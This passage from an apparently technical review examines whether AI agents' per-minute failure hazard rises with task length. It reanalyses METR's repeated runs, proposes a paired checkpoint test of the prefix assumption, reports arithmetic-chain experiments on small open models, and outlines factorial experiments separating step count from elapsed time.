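Part of the argument holds without the Weibull formula. The chance of two successes at length $t$ equals the chance of one success at the length where the cumulative hazard is twice as large. If a task's average hazard per minute never increases, doubling the cumulative hazard requires at least doubling the length, so the shift is at least one doubling. A shift reliably smaller than one doubling is evidence that the average hazard rises over at least part of the range. Zhao's estimator still assumes that the single-run curve is log-logistic.

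### METR's runs reanalyzed

Zhao applied the method to both of METR's public releases. The older release has 41,629 runs and the newer has 24,008. The frontier group in each is the set of models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, which includes five models in the older release and ten in the newer.

Runs that start together may succeed or fail together for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a busy server. Zhao therefore grouped runs into batches separated by at least an hour and repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches. In the older release, the 95% interval for $k$ was entirely above 1 for all five frontier models, with estimates from 2.3 to 4.1. In the newer release, only five of the ten models had enough runs in different batches, and the interval was entirely above 1 for three of those five.

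| Frontier model, newer release | Slope $\beta$ of the single-run curve | $k$ from pairs in different batches | 95% interval for $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.79 | 2.2 | 1.2 to 4.4 |
| o3 | 0.90 | 2.2 | 1.1 to 4.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.69 | 1.9 | 1.04 to 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.61 | 1.8 | 0.95 to 3.6 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 0.87 | 1.5 | 0.84 to 2.7 |

All five models have a $\beta$ below 1, so their single-run curves are consistent with a falling hazard. Accounting for the agreement between runs raises every estimate of $k$ above 1, although the intervals are wide and GPT-5.3-Codex is only just above 1. Zhao did not adjust the intervals for the number of models tested.

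The result is much weaker for tasks that people have completed under timed conditions. Across all pairs of runs, nine of the ten frontier models in the newer release have intervals above 1. When Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten did, compared with three of five in the older release. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks in the newer release rely on an expert's estimate of the human time, so dropping those tasks removes a good deal of data and widens the intervals.

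Lost data is only part of the explanation, because the estimates themselves also change. Across all eligible models in the newer release, the median $1/k$ is 0.66 with every task ($k$ of about 1.5), 0.78 with measured times only (about 1.3) and 0.98 with estimated times only (about 1.0). Both subsets are closer to a constant hazard than the full set, which suggests that combining the two kinds of task creates some of the apparent rise. However, the three medians cover different numbers of models, and Zhao has not established the cause.

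None of the main analyses gave an interval for $k$ entirely below 1, so they did not find a falling hazard within tasks, but they don't rule one out. As a check on the model, Zhao also estimated $k$ from sets of three runs. Among the ten frontier models, the two estimates differed significantly for only one in the newer release and none in the older. Among all 20 models in the newer release, they differed significantly for five.

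Two other papers reached similar conclusions in the same months. Zhao describes an anonymous submission to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2027, *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*. The submission fits the distribution of frailties to METR's repeated runs without assuming a formula for it, and also finds a $k$ above 1. Zhao also cites a preprint by Merlet Echavarría, which found that the 50% horizon for success in all four of four runs is on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for success in a single run. In the frailty model that ratio is $4^{1/k}$, so $k$ would be about 1.6. These results don't independently confirm one another, because they all come from METR's runs.

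Mahendrakar's *Three hazards under one horizon*, another preprint that Zhao discusses, argues that constant, rising and log-logistic hazards describe different levels of the same data. Which account is right barely affects the trend in 50% horizons, but it does affect forecasts of very reliable performance. Mahendrakar recommends using repeated attempts to measure how success rates vary between tasks, and publishing the results.

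The title of the ICLR submission overstates the evidence. Mixing easy and hard tasks can produce the entire decline that Hamilton and Ord reported, so the decline is not evidence that agents become safer as a task goes on. Any conclusion about whether they become less safe depends on assumptions that METR's data cannot fully test.

### What can bias the estimate

Correlation between runs makes $k$ look too large, because the method attributes all agreement between runs to the tasks. In one of Zhao's examples, a correlation of 0.1 gives an estimate of about 2.7 when the true value is 2. Real time can affect a result measured in human time in this way. For example, if an outage ruins every run launched in the same hour, those runs agree, and the hazard looks steeper. Comparing pairs of runs from different batches avoids the problem unless the fault lasts from one batch to the next. Zhao found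 no clear sign of extra correlation within batches, but the test would detect a correlation of 0.1 only 5 to 13% of the time.

Selective reruns can bias the estimate in the other direction. The method can use only tasks with at least two runs, so the estimate can depend on how tasks were chosen for reruns. When the true $k$ is 1, the estimate is 0.87 if a task's chance of entering the sample equals the agent's chance of failing it, and 0.58 if it equals the agent's chance of success. Dropping tasks that every model or no model solves, a seemingly harmless cleaning step, gives 0.59 in a similar example.

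Errors in human times usually make $k$ look too small. Random errors flatten both curves without closing the vertical gap between them, so the horizontal shift grows. Zhao used the error sizes that Barry estimated for METR to extrapolate back to error-free times. For the median frontier model, this raised $k$ from 1.9 to 2.3 in the newer release and from 2.6 to 2.9 in the older one. The correction assumes that recorded times scatter around the true ones. If the true times instead scatter around the recorded ones, as they might when an expert assigns the same round figure to several tasks, the errors cause no bias and the correction makes $k$ too large.

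The assumption that difficulty doesn't change with length matters most. Suppose every task has a constant hazard, but the hazard is 0.1 per hour in one-hour tasks, 0.2 in four-hour tasks and 0.4 in 16-hour tasks. The cumulative hazards are 0.1, 0.8 and 6.4, so each fourfold increase in length multiplies the cumulative hazard by eight. Since $4^{1.5} = 8$, the method would give a $k$ of 1.5, which would suggest that the hazard rises within each task, when it is actually constant within each task and higher from the start in longer ones.

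More repeated runs would not correct this, because they would only give a more precise estimate of how the total hazard grows with length. The ICLR submission makes the same point for difficulty that grows as a power of length, and acknowledges that its assumption of constant difficulty can't be tested with this kind of data.

Some evidence suggests that METR's tasks do not meet this assumption. In the frailty model, the nearly flat stretch in Nguyen and Fithian's curve would mean that agents almost never fail between the second and the thirtieth minute of any task, however long. A more plausible explanation is that METR's 30-minute tasks are easier per minute than its 2-minute ones. Such differences in difficulty would lower $k$ over that range but might raise it among the longest tasks, so the direction of the overall bias is unclear.

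### Why k cannot separate steps from elapsed time

Even a perfect estimate of $k$ would describe the hazard per minute of human time, which is neither of the agent's own clocks. In the additive model, a task that takes the agent $n$ steps and $\tau$ minutes of running time has a total hazard of $an + b\tau$, where $a$ is the risk per step and $b$ the risk per minute of running. If a person needs $t$ minutes for the task, the average hazard per human minute is

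$$a\,\frac{n}{t} + b\,\frac{\tau}{t}.$$

Two tasks that take a human the same time can therefore have different frailties because one needs more steps or more waiting. Khanal and colleagues' software tasks can need several times as many tool calls as document tasks that take people equally long. If each call carried a 1% risk of failure, an agent would complete 94% of tasks with 6 calls and 82% of tasks with 20. Some apparent hidden difficulty may just be an unrecorded difference in step count. A slow test suite could also make a task seem harder by adding elapsed time.

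The shape $k$ also can't show whether failures are step-driven or time-driven. Suppose the number of steps an agent needs grows as $t^{1.5}$, so that a task four times as long for a person takes eight times as many steps. A constant risk per step then gives a $k$ of 1.5. If running time grows as $t^{1.5}$ instead, perhaps because larger code bases have slower tests, a constant risk per minute of running also gives a $k$ of 1.5. Every failure is step-driven in the first case and time-driven in the second, but the pattern of passes and failures would be the same. Zhao used the runs' start times to form batches, but did not use the number of steps or the running time to estimate $k$.

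## Running the same task at two lengths

The estimates of $k$ from repeated runs describe the hazard within a task only if the prefix assumption holds. Suppose an agent must enter 24 invoices into a spreadsheet, and a longer job has the same 24 invoices followed by 24 more. Under the prefix assumption, the agent is as likely to enter the first 24 correctly in the long job as in the short one. The assumption could fail if having more invoices makes the agent more likely to copy from the wrong one or check each one less carefully.

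Suppose the agent completes the short job 90% of the time and the long one 60% of the time. Two different explanations fit these results.

| | First 24 right in the short job | First 24 right in the long job | Second 24 right, given the first 24 | Whole long job right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix assumption holds | 90% | 90% | 67% | 60% |
| Prefix assumption fails | 90% | 70% | 86% | 60% |

If the assumption holds, the second half of the long job is riskier than the first, so the hazard rises. If the assumption fails as in the bottom row, the first half is riskier, so the hazard falls. A benchmark that records only whether each job ended correctly would show success rates of 90% and 60% in both cases.

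### One curve through the end points

Zhao proves that no analysis of end-of-task scores can reveal when the prefix assumption fails. Let $P(s \mid c)$ be the probability that a run of a task with $c$ steps makes no error in its first $s$ steps. These scores measure only $D(c) = P(c \mid c)$, the chance of getting every step right. The proof assumes that $D(c)$ never rises as tasks get longer. A single curve $Q$ can then start at 1, equal $D(c)$ at each tested length, and between two tested lengths take the value at the longer one. Since $Q$ never rises, it is a valid survival curve. If tasks of every length followed $Q$, the prefix assumption would hold and every end-of-task score would be the same.

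The curve $Q$ need not resemble what the agent really did. It only has to match the scores.

Some scores contradict the prefix assumption, such as a higher success rate on the longer version. Repeated runs can also reveal a contradiction that averages hide. Suppose the agent always succeeds on half the 24-step instances and never on the rest, but succeeds half the time on every 48-step instance. The average is 50% at both lengths. Under the prefix assumption, extra steps cannot raise an instance's chance of success, so equal averages would mean that no instance's chance had changed. Yet repeated runs of the same instance always have the same outcome at 24 steps and often have different outcomes at 48. If longer tasks have harder early steps, however, success usually just falls faster with length, and the scores don't reveal that the assumption is false.

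The estimate of $k$ can therefore combine two effects. If $H(s \mid c)$ is the cumulative hazard after $s$ steps of a task with $c$ steps, then for lengths $a < b$

$$\log\frac{H(b \mid b)}{H(a \mid a)} = \log\frac{H(b \mid b)}{H(a \mid b)} + \log\frac{H(a \mid b)}{H(a \mid a)}.$$

The first term on the right is the growth of the cumulative hazard within the longer task, and the second is the effect of task length on the steps that both tasks share. In the bottom row of the invoice table, the cumulative hazards are 0.105 for the short job, 0.357 for the first half of the long job and 0.511 for all of it. With base-2 logarithms, the left side gives an apparent $k$ of 2.3, of which 0.5 comes from growth within the long job and 1.8 from the effect of length. From this value, an analyst would conclude that the hazard rises steeply during a job, when it actually falls.

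### The paired test

Checkpoints make the assumption testable. Zhao's procedure has five steps:

1. Build a long task that begins with the whole of the short task, with the same content, correct answers and scoring.
2. Choose a checkpoint in advance, such as the end of the short task.
3. Run each instance several times at both lengths and count how many runs are still correct at the checkpoint.
4. For each instance, subtract the long version's share of correct runs from the short version's.
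5. Average these differences and compare the result with what chance would produce.

The last step is a sign-flip test. If length makes no difference, an instance with 7 correct runs at the short length and 5 at the long one could just as easily have had 5 and 7. The analyst therefore randomly keeps or flips the sign of each instance's difference, recalculates the average, and repeats this thousands of times. If the real average is larger than nearly all the recalculated ones, the analyst rejects the assumption that length makes no difference. The test needs no formula for the hazard or for how difficulty varies, but it requires independent runs, including between the two lengths. Because a rejection shows only that the two prompts gave different results, the prompts must differ only in length.

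An average can hide changes that cancel out, as when length helps some instances and harms others. With $n$ runs at each length, of which $K$ and $K'$ are correct at the checkpoint, the average over instances of

$$\frac{K(K-1) + K'(K'-1)}{n(n-1)} - \frac{2KK'}{n^2}$$

estimates the mean squared change in an instance's chance of success. The true value of this quantity is zero only if no instance changes.

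An analyst can still test a weaker version of the assumption without paired data by running each instance at one randomly chosen length and comparing the two groups at the checkpoint. A difference between the groups shows that the distribution of early success depends on length. If there is no difference, length could have had no effect, or it could have made some instances easier and others harder in a way that left the distribution the same.

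### Four experiments on chains of arithmetic

Zhao tested the assumption on a task that Raju and Netrapalli had used to study errors in language models. The prompt gives a starting number $x_0$ and two lists of coefficients, and the model has to calculate

$$x_k = a_k x_{k-1} + b_k$$

for each $k$ in turn. If $x_0 = 3$ and the first coefficients are 2 and 1, then $x_1 = 7$. If the next are 1 and 2, then $x_2 = 9$. In Zhao's version every value is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the arithmetic stays easy, but the model has to find the right pair of coefficients each time. The model works through the whole chain in one reply, so the chain is a series of operations within a single agent step.

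Each experiment ran 100 new instances eight times at each length, for 800 runs per length. Three experiments used Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on. The fourth used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with chains of 48 and 96 operations because the model almost never failed in the first 24. Zhao fixed the main analyses and froze the code before seeing any results, but did not deposit the plans in an external registry.

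In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 operations right when the chain ended there, compared with 573 of 800 when it continued to 48. The short version did better on 65 of the 100 instances, worse on 17, and the same on 18. The later experiments repeated the result.

| Experiment | Lengths compared | Lead of the short version on the shared operations, in percentage points | 95% interval |
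|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 | 10.7 to 20.1 |
| Replication, same settings | 24 and 48 | 14.0 | 9.8 to 18.4 |
| Replication, the model's recommended settings | 24 and 48 | 12.8 | 8.3 to 17.6 |
| Decomposition, Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 | 5.1 to 14.1 |
| Second model, gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 | 26.0 to 36.7 |

The settings control how randomly the model picks its words. The two replication rows come from one experiment, which also included a chain of 36 operations at the recommended settings. Lengthening the chain from 24 to 36 operations lowered the score on the first 24 by 9.4 points, and lengthening it from 36 to 48 lowered that score by another 3.4, a barely significant drop.

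On Qwen3-8B, the harm came late in the shared part. At the recommended settings, the two versions were level after six operations and only 2 points apart after 18. Among runs still correct after 18 operations, 1.8% failed in the next six if the chain ended at 24, compared with 13.4% if it continued to 48. The short version may have failed less often here because the last entries in a list are easy to find. The harm was more widespread on gpt-oss-20b. Among its runs still correct after 24 operations, 7.2% failed on operations 25 to 30 in the long version, compared with 1.6% in the short one.

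An effect this large could be detected without pairing. Zhao randomly split the replication's instances in half 200 times, each time keeping only one length for each half. The halves differed significantly in every split. For the smaller effect in the decomposition experiment, they differed significantly in 76% of splits.

### Longer lists or longer answers?

Doubling the chain makes the model read longer lists and produce more values. To separate these two effects, Zhao added versions with an extra instruction to output only the first values, for example the first 24 from lists of 48. The total effect then splits into three parts, shown here in percentage points.

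| Change | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the instruction | −3.3 | 3.3 |
| Doubling the lists | 11.5 | 16.9 |
| Asking for all the values and dropping the instruction | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| Total | 9.5 | 31.5 |

A positive number means the change lowered accuracy on the shared operations. Doubling the lists lowered accuracy the most on both models. It added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's prompt, far too few for the usual explanations of long-context failures to apply. But the model also wrote 1.42 times as many tokens when the lists were longer, so the drop could come from difficulty finding the right entry or keeping track of longer reasoning.

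The errors do not settle this. Of 1,066 first errors that Zhao could check, 727 matched what the model would get by taking a coefficient from one or two places away, but 402 of the same errors also matched a coefficient five or six places away. With only ten possible values, many such matches arise by chance.

The effect of asking for more values is less certain. On Qwen3-8B it could be zero, although the replication had found a small effect of 3.7 points. On gpt-oss-20b it was clearly positive, but some of it came from runs that produced no readable answer. In the long version, 69 of the 800 runs were unreadable, 21 of them because they ran out of tokens. No other version had more than 17 unreadable runs. Zhao counted them all as failures, as planned. If all 69 had got the shared operations right, the total effect would still be at least 22.8 points, but the effect of asking for more values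 could be as small as 2.7. Leaving out the unreadable runs in every version gives a total effect of 27.0 points, with 8.2 points from asking for more values.

### The second half and a fresh start

The same runs also show how the hazard changes within a long chain, without relying on the prefix assumption. If an instance's average hazard per operation doesn't grow, the second 24 operations add no more hazard than the first 24. The chance of getting all 48 right is then at least the square of the chance of getting 24 right, so an 80% chance at the halfway point implies at least 64% at the end. In the pilot, the observed success rate was 49.5 percentage points below this minimum. The shortfall was 52 to 64 points in the later Qwen3-8B experiments and 13 points for gpt-oss-20b at 96 operations. So for at least some instances, hazard built up faster in the second half.

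These data show both a rising hazard and an effect of task length, so estimates of $k$ from end-of-task scores should be too high, and they were. When Zhao applied the repeated-run method to the pilot's final scores, as if they came from an ordinary benchmark, the estimate was about 7.4. The same method applied to two checkpoints within the long runs gave about 3.8. In the replication, the two estimates were 5.2 and 3.6 at the pilot's settings, and 6.3 and 4.9 at the recommended ones, though the last gap could be due to chance. In each case, the final scores correctly indicated a rising hazard but made the rise look too steep.

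A restart removed most of the extra risk. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B operations 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the true value of $x_{24}$. Its failure rate fell to between 1.4% and 4.6% per block of six operations, about the same as in an ordinary 24-operation chain. The restart both shortened the lists and removed the model's earlier reasoning, so it does not show which change lowered the failure rate.

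A developer would need a way to verify the intermediate value before restarting from it. Recombining the pieces can also introduce errors. When Hou and colleagues had models split long strings of matrix operations, Gemini 2.5 Pro combined correct pieces into a correct answer more than 99% of the time, but the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 82% of the time with two pieces and 76% with three.

### Other work in the same prompt

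A model can also do worse on a question because it has to answer unrelated ones in the same prompt. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, selected questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three, then put several in one prompt. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points with ten questions per prompt. This drop was measured against fresh runs of the single questions, so it doesn't come from selecting lucky answers. With six questions drawn from the whole set, Opus 5 lost 0.9 points, while the much smaller R1 Qwen 7B lost 25.5.

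Li and colleagues attribute the drop to models reasoning less about each question. As the number of questions $m$ in the prompt grew, the reasoning tokens spent on each one shrank roughly as $m^{-0.54}$ in the median case, so a question in a ten-question prompt gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. Models can still answer easy questions with less reasoning, but they start to fail those that need long reasoning. The same questions tended to fail in prompts of different sizes, which supports this account. However, the detailed token counts come only from open models, and it is unknown why the reasoning shrinks.

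Zhao's chains do not fit this explanation well. When the chain doubled in length, Qwen3-8B wrote 195 tokens per operation instead of 144 and still made more mistakes. Zhao also tested independent sums that needed no lookup. Doubling their number lowered accuracy on the first 24 by 3.6 points, and tokens per sum fell from 54 to 48. Li and colleagues would predict a change in this direction, but the fall in tokens is only 11%, compared with 31% from their median figure.

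It is still unclear whether dependence between operations makes the length effect worse. Accuracy fell by more percentage points on the chains, but errors rose by a larger proportion on the separate sums, which started at 99.9% accuracy.

The number of items a model has to process may matter more than the amount of text. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested models on batches of simple items, such as film reviews to classify. Accuracy fell slightly at roughly 20 to 100 items and collapsed with more, and the number of items had a stronger effect than the length of the context. But extra text can also change a model's behavior. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) took nearly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens and let the model continue with different material in the prompt. With as few as 128 extra prompt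 tokens, the model was more likely to stop reasoning and less likely to check its work, even though the earlier reasoning was identical.

Raju and Netrapalli's idea that small attention errors build up to a threshold offers a possible mechanism. In their formula, the typical size of the total error grows in proportion to the task's length $c$. In the simplest case, with two directions in which the output can go wrong, the chance of a fully correct answer is

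$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{1}{r c^2}\right),$$

where $r$ is a noise rate. If accuracy is 95% at 24 operations, it falls to 53% at 48, whereas a constant hazard would give 90%.

On this account, a longer list could add noise from the start, which would break the prefix assumption. But Raju and Netrapalli scored only complete answers and lengthened the lists and the output together, so their results cannot show whether early operations got harder. Extra noise throughout the task also doesn't explain why Qwen3-8B's errors were concentrated near the end of the shared part. Raju and Netrapalli found that labeling each digit with its place made multiplication more accurate. Numbering the coefficients in Zhao's lists would be a simple test of whether lookup is the problem.

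### From arithmetic to agents

An older puzzle result hinted that task size affects when a model fails. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the same 1,023 moves that solve the puzzle for 10, so the model failed earlier on moves that the two puzzles share. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that models deliberately cut long lists of moves short, which makes the point of failure hard to interpret. Zhao tried the same puzzle first and abandoned it, partly because 68 of 148 failures came from misapplying the rule at one particular move.

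Zhao's experiments have a cleaner design, but they cover one artificial task and two small open models, with no tools and no environment that responds. Even on this task, error rates varied between sets of instances. Qwen3-8B failed on the last six operations of a 24-operation chain 1.8% of the time in one experiment and 5.4% in another, at the same settings. The experiments also did not vary elapsed time. Longer replies take longer to write, but no file changed and no login expired in the meantime, so time could not cause failures in the usual ways.

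Agent benchmarks do not yet provide the data for a paired test. *MedCTA* (2026), a benchmark of medical agents, records how many runs still match a reference solution after each step. For GPT-4o the share was 33% after one step, 18% after two and 2% after three. These shares serve as checkpoints, but an agent can leave the reference path without making a mistake, and the benchmark doesn't present the same task at two lengths. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lengthens tasks systematically. One method inserts new steps between the existing ones, so the early steps of the two versions differ. The other joins independent tasks, which could support a paired test if the first task stayed the same and received its own score.

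If agents behave like the models in these experiments, the size of the task given at the start can cause failure independently of the number of steps already taken. An agent asked to fix ten bugs might do worse on the first bug than an agent asked to fix only that one, even though neither has taken any steps yet. Checking the agent's work every few steps would not remove that risk, but giving it one bug at a time might, even if the total number of steps stayed the same.

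An experimenter who adds steps by assigning a longer job also makes the task larger. If a 120-step job fails more often than a 60-step one, comparing the first 60 steps of each would show whether the longer job was already riskier before the extra steps began. Task size can't explain every rise in the hazard, though. Serval's records reached the model one at a time, so the increase in missed duplicates did not depend on a long list in the first prompt.

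## Experiments that vary steps and elapsed time independently

An experimenter can separate the effects of steps and elapsed time by giving an agent the same tasks many times and randomly choosing each run's number of steps and duration. Suppose an agent takes three steps a minute and needs 30 steps to repair some code. Half the runs get 30 extra steps that contribute nothing to the repair, and waits between steps, where needed, make each run last either 20 minutes or an hour. Statisticians call this a factorial design because it includes every combination of the two factors. The table shows the success rates that the additive model predicts with the risks used earlier, 0.004 per step and 0.008 per minute.

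| | Run lasts 20 minutes | Run lasts 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 steps | 76% | 55% |
| 60 steps | 67% | 49% |

If only steps caused failures, the two columns would be identical. If only time did, the two rows would be.

### Adding steps without adding difficulty

The four versions should otherwise be identical, so the experimenter holds constant the model version, its settings, the tools, the starting files and the test that decides success. The prompt should describe the same job in every version, because a longer assignment can make even the first part of a task harder. Starting one run of each version at the same time spreads the effects of a busy server or an unexpected update evenly across the versions.

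An extra step might be a tool call that returns a fixed reply, such as a check that the disk has free space. The software that runs the agent can force this call at set points, so the agent doesn't choose when to make it. Each call adds text to the context, so the 30-step version needs the same text pasted in as a single block. Otherwise, context length alone could explain a difference between the versions. An extra step might also help the agent by giving it another chance to think about the repair, so it is best to switch off reasoning during these steps.

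Disk checks can show whether a longer history makes later work worse, but they omit part of the step risk because they can't break the code as an ordinary edit can. To include that risk, the experimenter could spread the same edits over more steps, for instance by allowing one edit per step instead of two. The effect might be small, since Mittal found that success fell at about the same rate whether the operations came in one turn or in many. Adding real work would raise the risk more but also change the task.

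Agents will not always take the planned number of steps. One run may need 25 steps for the repair and another 45, and the run that needs 45 is more likely to be going badly. The analysis should therefore compare runs by the version they were assigned to, not by the number of steps they took.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger. The experiment placed a program between agents and their tools that could delay, drop or corrupt the tools' replies. The faults cut the average score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Yet among completed runs with at least one fault, those with more faults scored no worse, and perhaps slightly better. Agents that kept calling tools met more faults but also produced more partial answers, so comparing runs only by their number of faults would have led to the wrong conclusion that faults were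 harmless.

Iannillo and colleagues also ran every task with their program in place but passing all messages through unchanged. Scores did not differ significantly from those without the program. An experiment with waits needs a similar control, in which the waiting code runs but waits for zero seconds.

### What keeps running during a wait

An agent can wait for an hour while everything else stops, while only the outside world keeps changing, or while only the servers keep running. These waits test different causes of failure.

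In a full freeze, the experimenter stops the model server, the agent's software, the files, other people's edits and every clock the agent can read. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out that models observe only tokens, so a full freeze should not affect success and can be used to check the experiment. If frozen runs fail more often, something probably kept running, such as the expiry timer of a login on a remote server. Experimenters can fully freeze only models they run themselves, because they can't stop a company's servers.

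In a world-only wait, the agent and the model server stop, but colleagues keep editing files and logins keep expiring. The experimenter should schedule these events by the clock, not by step. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) used a fixed chance of a fault at each tool step, which exposes longer tasks to more faults. With a 10% chance per step, a 5-step task has a 41% chance of at least one fault and a 10-step task has a 65% chance. In a factorial experiment, that rule would make outside faults depend on the number of steps instead of elapsed time.

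In a simulated environment, experimenters can advance the clock by an hour instantly, so testing long waits takes little real time. *Timely Machine* (2026) used a similar method in text adventure games, where the researchers could assign any delay to each action without waiting for it.

In a server-only wait, the files and logins stay unchanged while the model server and the agent's software keep running. An hour's wait would probably reveal little, since Cotroneo and Cukic found almost no effect on users in 36 hours. A more practical test would randomly assign runs to a freshly restarted server or to one that has been up for a month, so that neither group would have to wait.

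The placement of the waits matters too. A single two-hour pause could trigger a rule like Claude Code's one-hour idle limit, while 60 pauses of two minutes would not. A pause in the middle of a tool call can also break the connection. Iannillo and colleagues set their delays to 30 seconds because the connection timed out after 60, and a timeout would have been a different fault.

Telling the agent the time is a separate treatment from varying steps or elapsed time. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) found that negotiating agents closed nearly every deal when the limit was a number of turns. Under clock limits, they often did much better if they could see how much time remained. An experiment should therefore show a clock in all conditions or in none, unless it is meant to measure the clock's effect.

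### Finding where the damage is stored

Suppose runs that wait for an hour fail more often. Resetting one part of the system after the wait can show where the damage is. The experimenter assigns each run at random to one of these resets, or to none:

- a fresh context with a correct description of the work so far;
- a restart of the agent's software or the model server;
- a new login;
- notes restored from a saved copy.

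A restart may take a minute, so the other runs should pause for a minute too. The runs that keep their old context also need the correct description. Otherwise, a fresh context might seem to help when the description alone caused the improvement, much as a message with the true count was enough to correct the model in Serval's experiment. AgingBench similarly located memory failures by replacing parts of the memory with perfect substitutes.

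A reset shows where the damage is stored, but not whether steps or time caused it. A fresh context could help because mistakes had accumulated over 60 steps or because the files in the old context were out of date. Combining resets with different step counts and types of wait can distinguish these explanations. The table lists the results expected from each likely cause. A full freeze should have no effect, whatever the cause.

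| Likely cause | Extra steps in the same time | World-only wait | Server-only wait | Reset that should help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier mistakes in the context | More failures | No change | No change | Fresh context |
| Long context | More failures, unless both versions have equal text | No change | No change | Fresh context |
| Outdated information | No change | More failures | No change | Fresh context with current files |
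| Expiring login | No change | Jump in failures at the expiry time | No change | New login |
| Idle-session rule | No change | No change | Jump in failures after a long pause | New session |
| Server aging | More failures if requests cause the aging | No change | More failures | Server restart |
| Silent model update | No change | No change | Change in every version from the same date | Return to the old model version |
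| Damaged notes | More failures if the agent rewrites its notes as it works | No change | More failures if a scheduled job rewrites them | Restored notes |

Earlier mistakes and a long context produce almost the same pattern of failure. An experimenter can tell them apart by correcting the mistakes while keeping the context length fixed, as Sinha and colleagues did with their rewritten histories.

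### Agents that act while the clock runs

Few experiments have changed elapsed time directly. In one, by Hu and Wang, an agent manages a simulated bus route. Every 15 simulated minutes, a language model chooses a rule for how long buses should pause at stops, and the main measure is how long passengers wait. In the standard version, the simulation stops while the model answers. Hu and Wang repeated the test with the simulation still running during that time, so the model's real response time, a median of 48 to 55 seconds, delayed each choice.

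In both versions, the agent made a decision every 15 minutes for eight simulated hours, so the number of steps stayed the same. Average passenger waiting time rose 3.05%, from 424.9 to 437.9 seconds (95% interval 0 to 6.8%). The rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.07, or 0.50 after correction for multiple tests).

The simulation applies new choices only every five minutes, so a 50-second answer and a four-minute answer take effect at the same moment. This may be why a harsher test, which doubled every delay and added a minute, gave almost the same rise, 3.1%. The agent also followed the recommendation from its memory every time, so a late answer probably often confirmed the rule already in force. On 25 routes where conditions changed during the day, applying every decision five minutes late made no significant difference either. These tests measure the effect of late actions and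 don't show whether an agent gets worse after running for hours.

Late actions did far more harm in an experiment in *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews et al., 2026). Its timed tasks include ordering a cab if colleagues don't reply within three minutes. With the simulated clock running while the models answered, Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded on 8.1% of these tasks and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort on none. Without the response delay, success rose to 26.7% and 34.4%. With the clock running, switching GPT-5 from high to minimal effort raised its score on the timed tasks to 5.2%, but lowered it from 69.2% to 31.9% on tasks that mainly required a long series of changes. Elapsed time clearly caused failures here, but through the tasks' own deadlines. The agents may also have taken different numbers of steps with and without the delay.

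Slow responses also hurt performance in games that keep running while the agent responds. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which takes about 19 seconds to respond, with Jev, which takes about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six types of game when the game paused for each response. When the game kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. The slower model also gets fewer chances to act in a running game, so the comparison varies the number of steps as well as elapsed time.

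Changing the agent's reasoning effort has the same problem. In *LOLPlay* (2026), a test on the video game League of Legends, lowering GPT-6 Astra's effort from high to low cut its response time from 16.67 to 7.47 seconds. Responses per game rose from 27.1 to 43.9, and success rose from 16.7% to 25.0%. The improvement could come from quicker responses, more responses or the change in reasoning. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) instead measures time in tokens, and its game advances after the model writes a set number of them. This gives the same time pressure on any hardware, but it makes tokens and elapsed time impossible to separate.

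Studies that insert delays into agents' work have not yet shown how delay alone affects success. Delayed replies made up only about 1.5% of the fault mix used by Iannillo and colleagues, who did not report their effect separately. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) inserted one-second delays into ChatDev, a system of agents that write software together, but measured only running time, not success. Delaying one model call lengthened runs by 48 seconds on average, and delaying one message between agents lengthened them by 59 seconds. They interpret this as a small delay spreading through later steps.

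Chance is another plausible explanation. ChatDev's runs probably vary in length anyway, so a random difference of a minute would look like a huge effect of a one-second delay. The medians were much lower, at about 14 and 7 seconds. If waits do change how many steps agents take, an experiment that varies elapsed time also has to record the steps. None of these studies varied steps and elapsed time separately.

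### Testing whether the two effects add

In the additive model, $-\log S = an + bt$ for a run with $n$ steps and $t$ minutes. Let $H_{n,t}$ be $-\log S$ in each of the four versions. The effect of 30 extra steps should then be the same in short and long runs, so the interaction contrast should be zero:

$$(H_{60,60} - H_{30,60}) - (H_{60,20} - H_{30,20}) = 0.$$

In the example, the extra steps raise the negative logarithm of the success rate by 0.12 both in an hour (0.72 − 0.60) and in 20 minutes (0.40 − 0.28). They lower the success rate itself by about 6 percentage points in an hour and 9 in 20 minutes. An analyst who compared success rates without taking logarithms would wrongly conclude that steps and time interact.

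The contrast can be zero even if the hazards aren't constant. For example, it is zero when each step is riskier than the one before, as long as the step risk doesn't depend on elapsed time. Testing whether the step risk is constant would require a third step count, such as 90.

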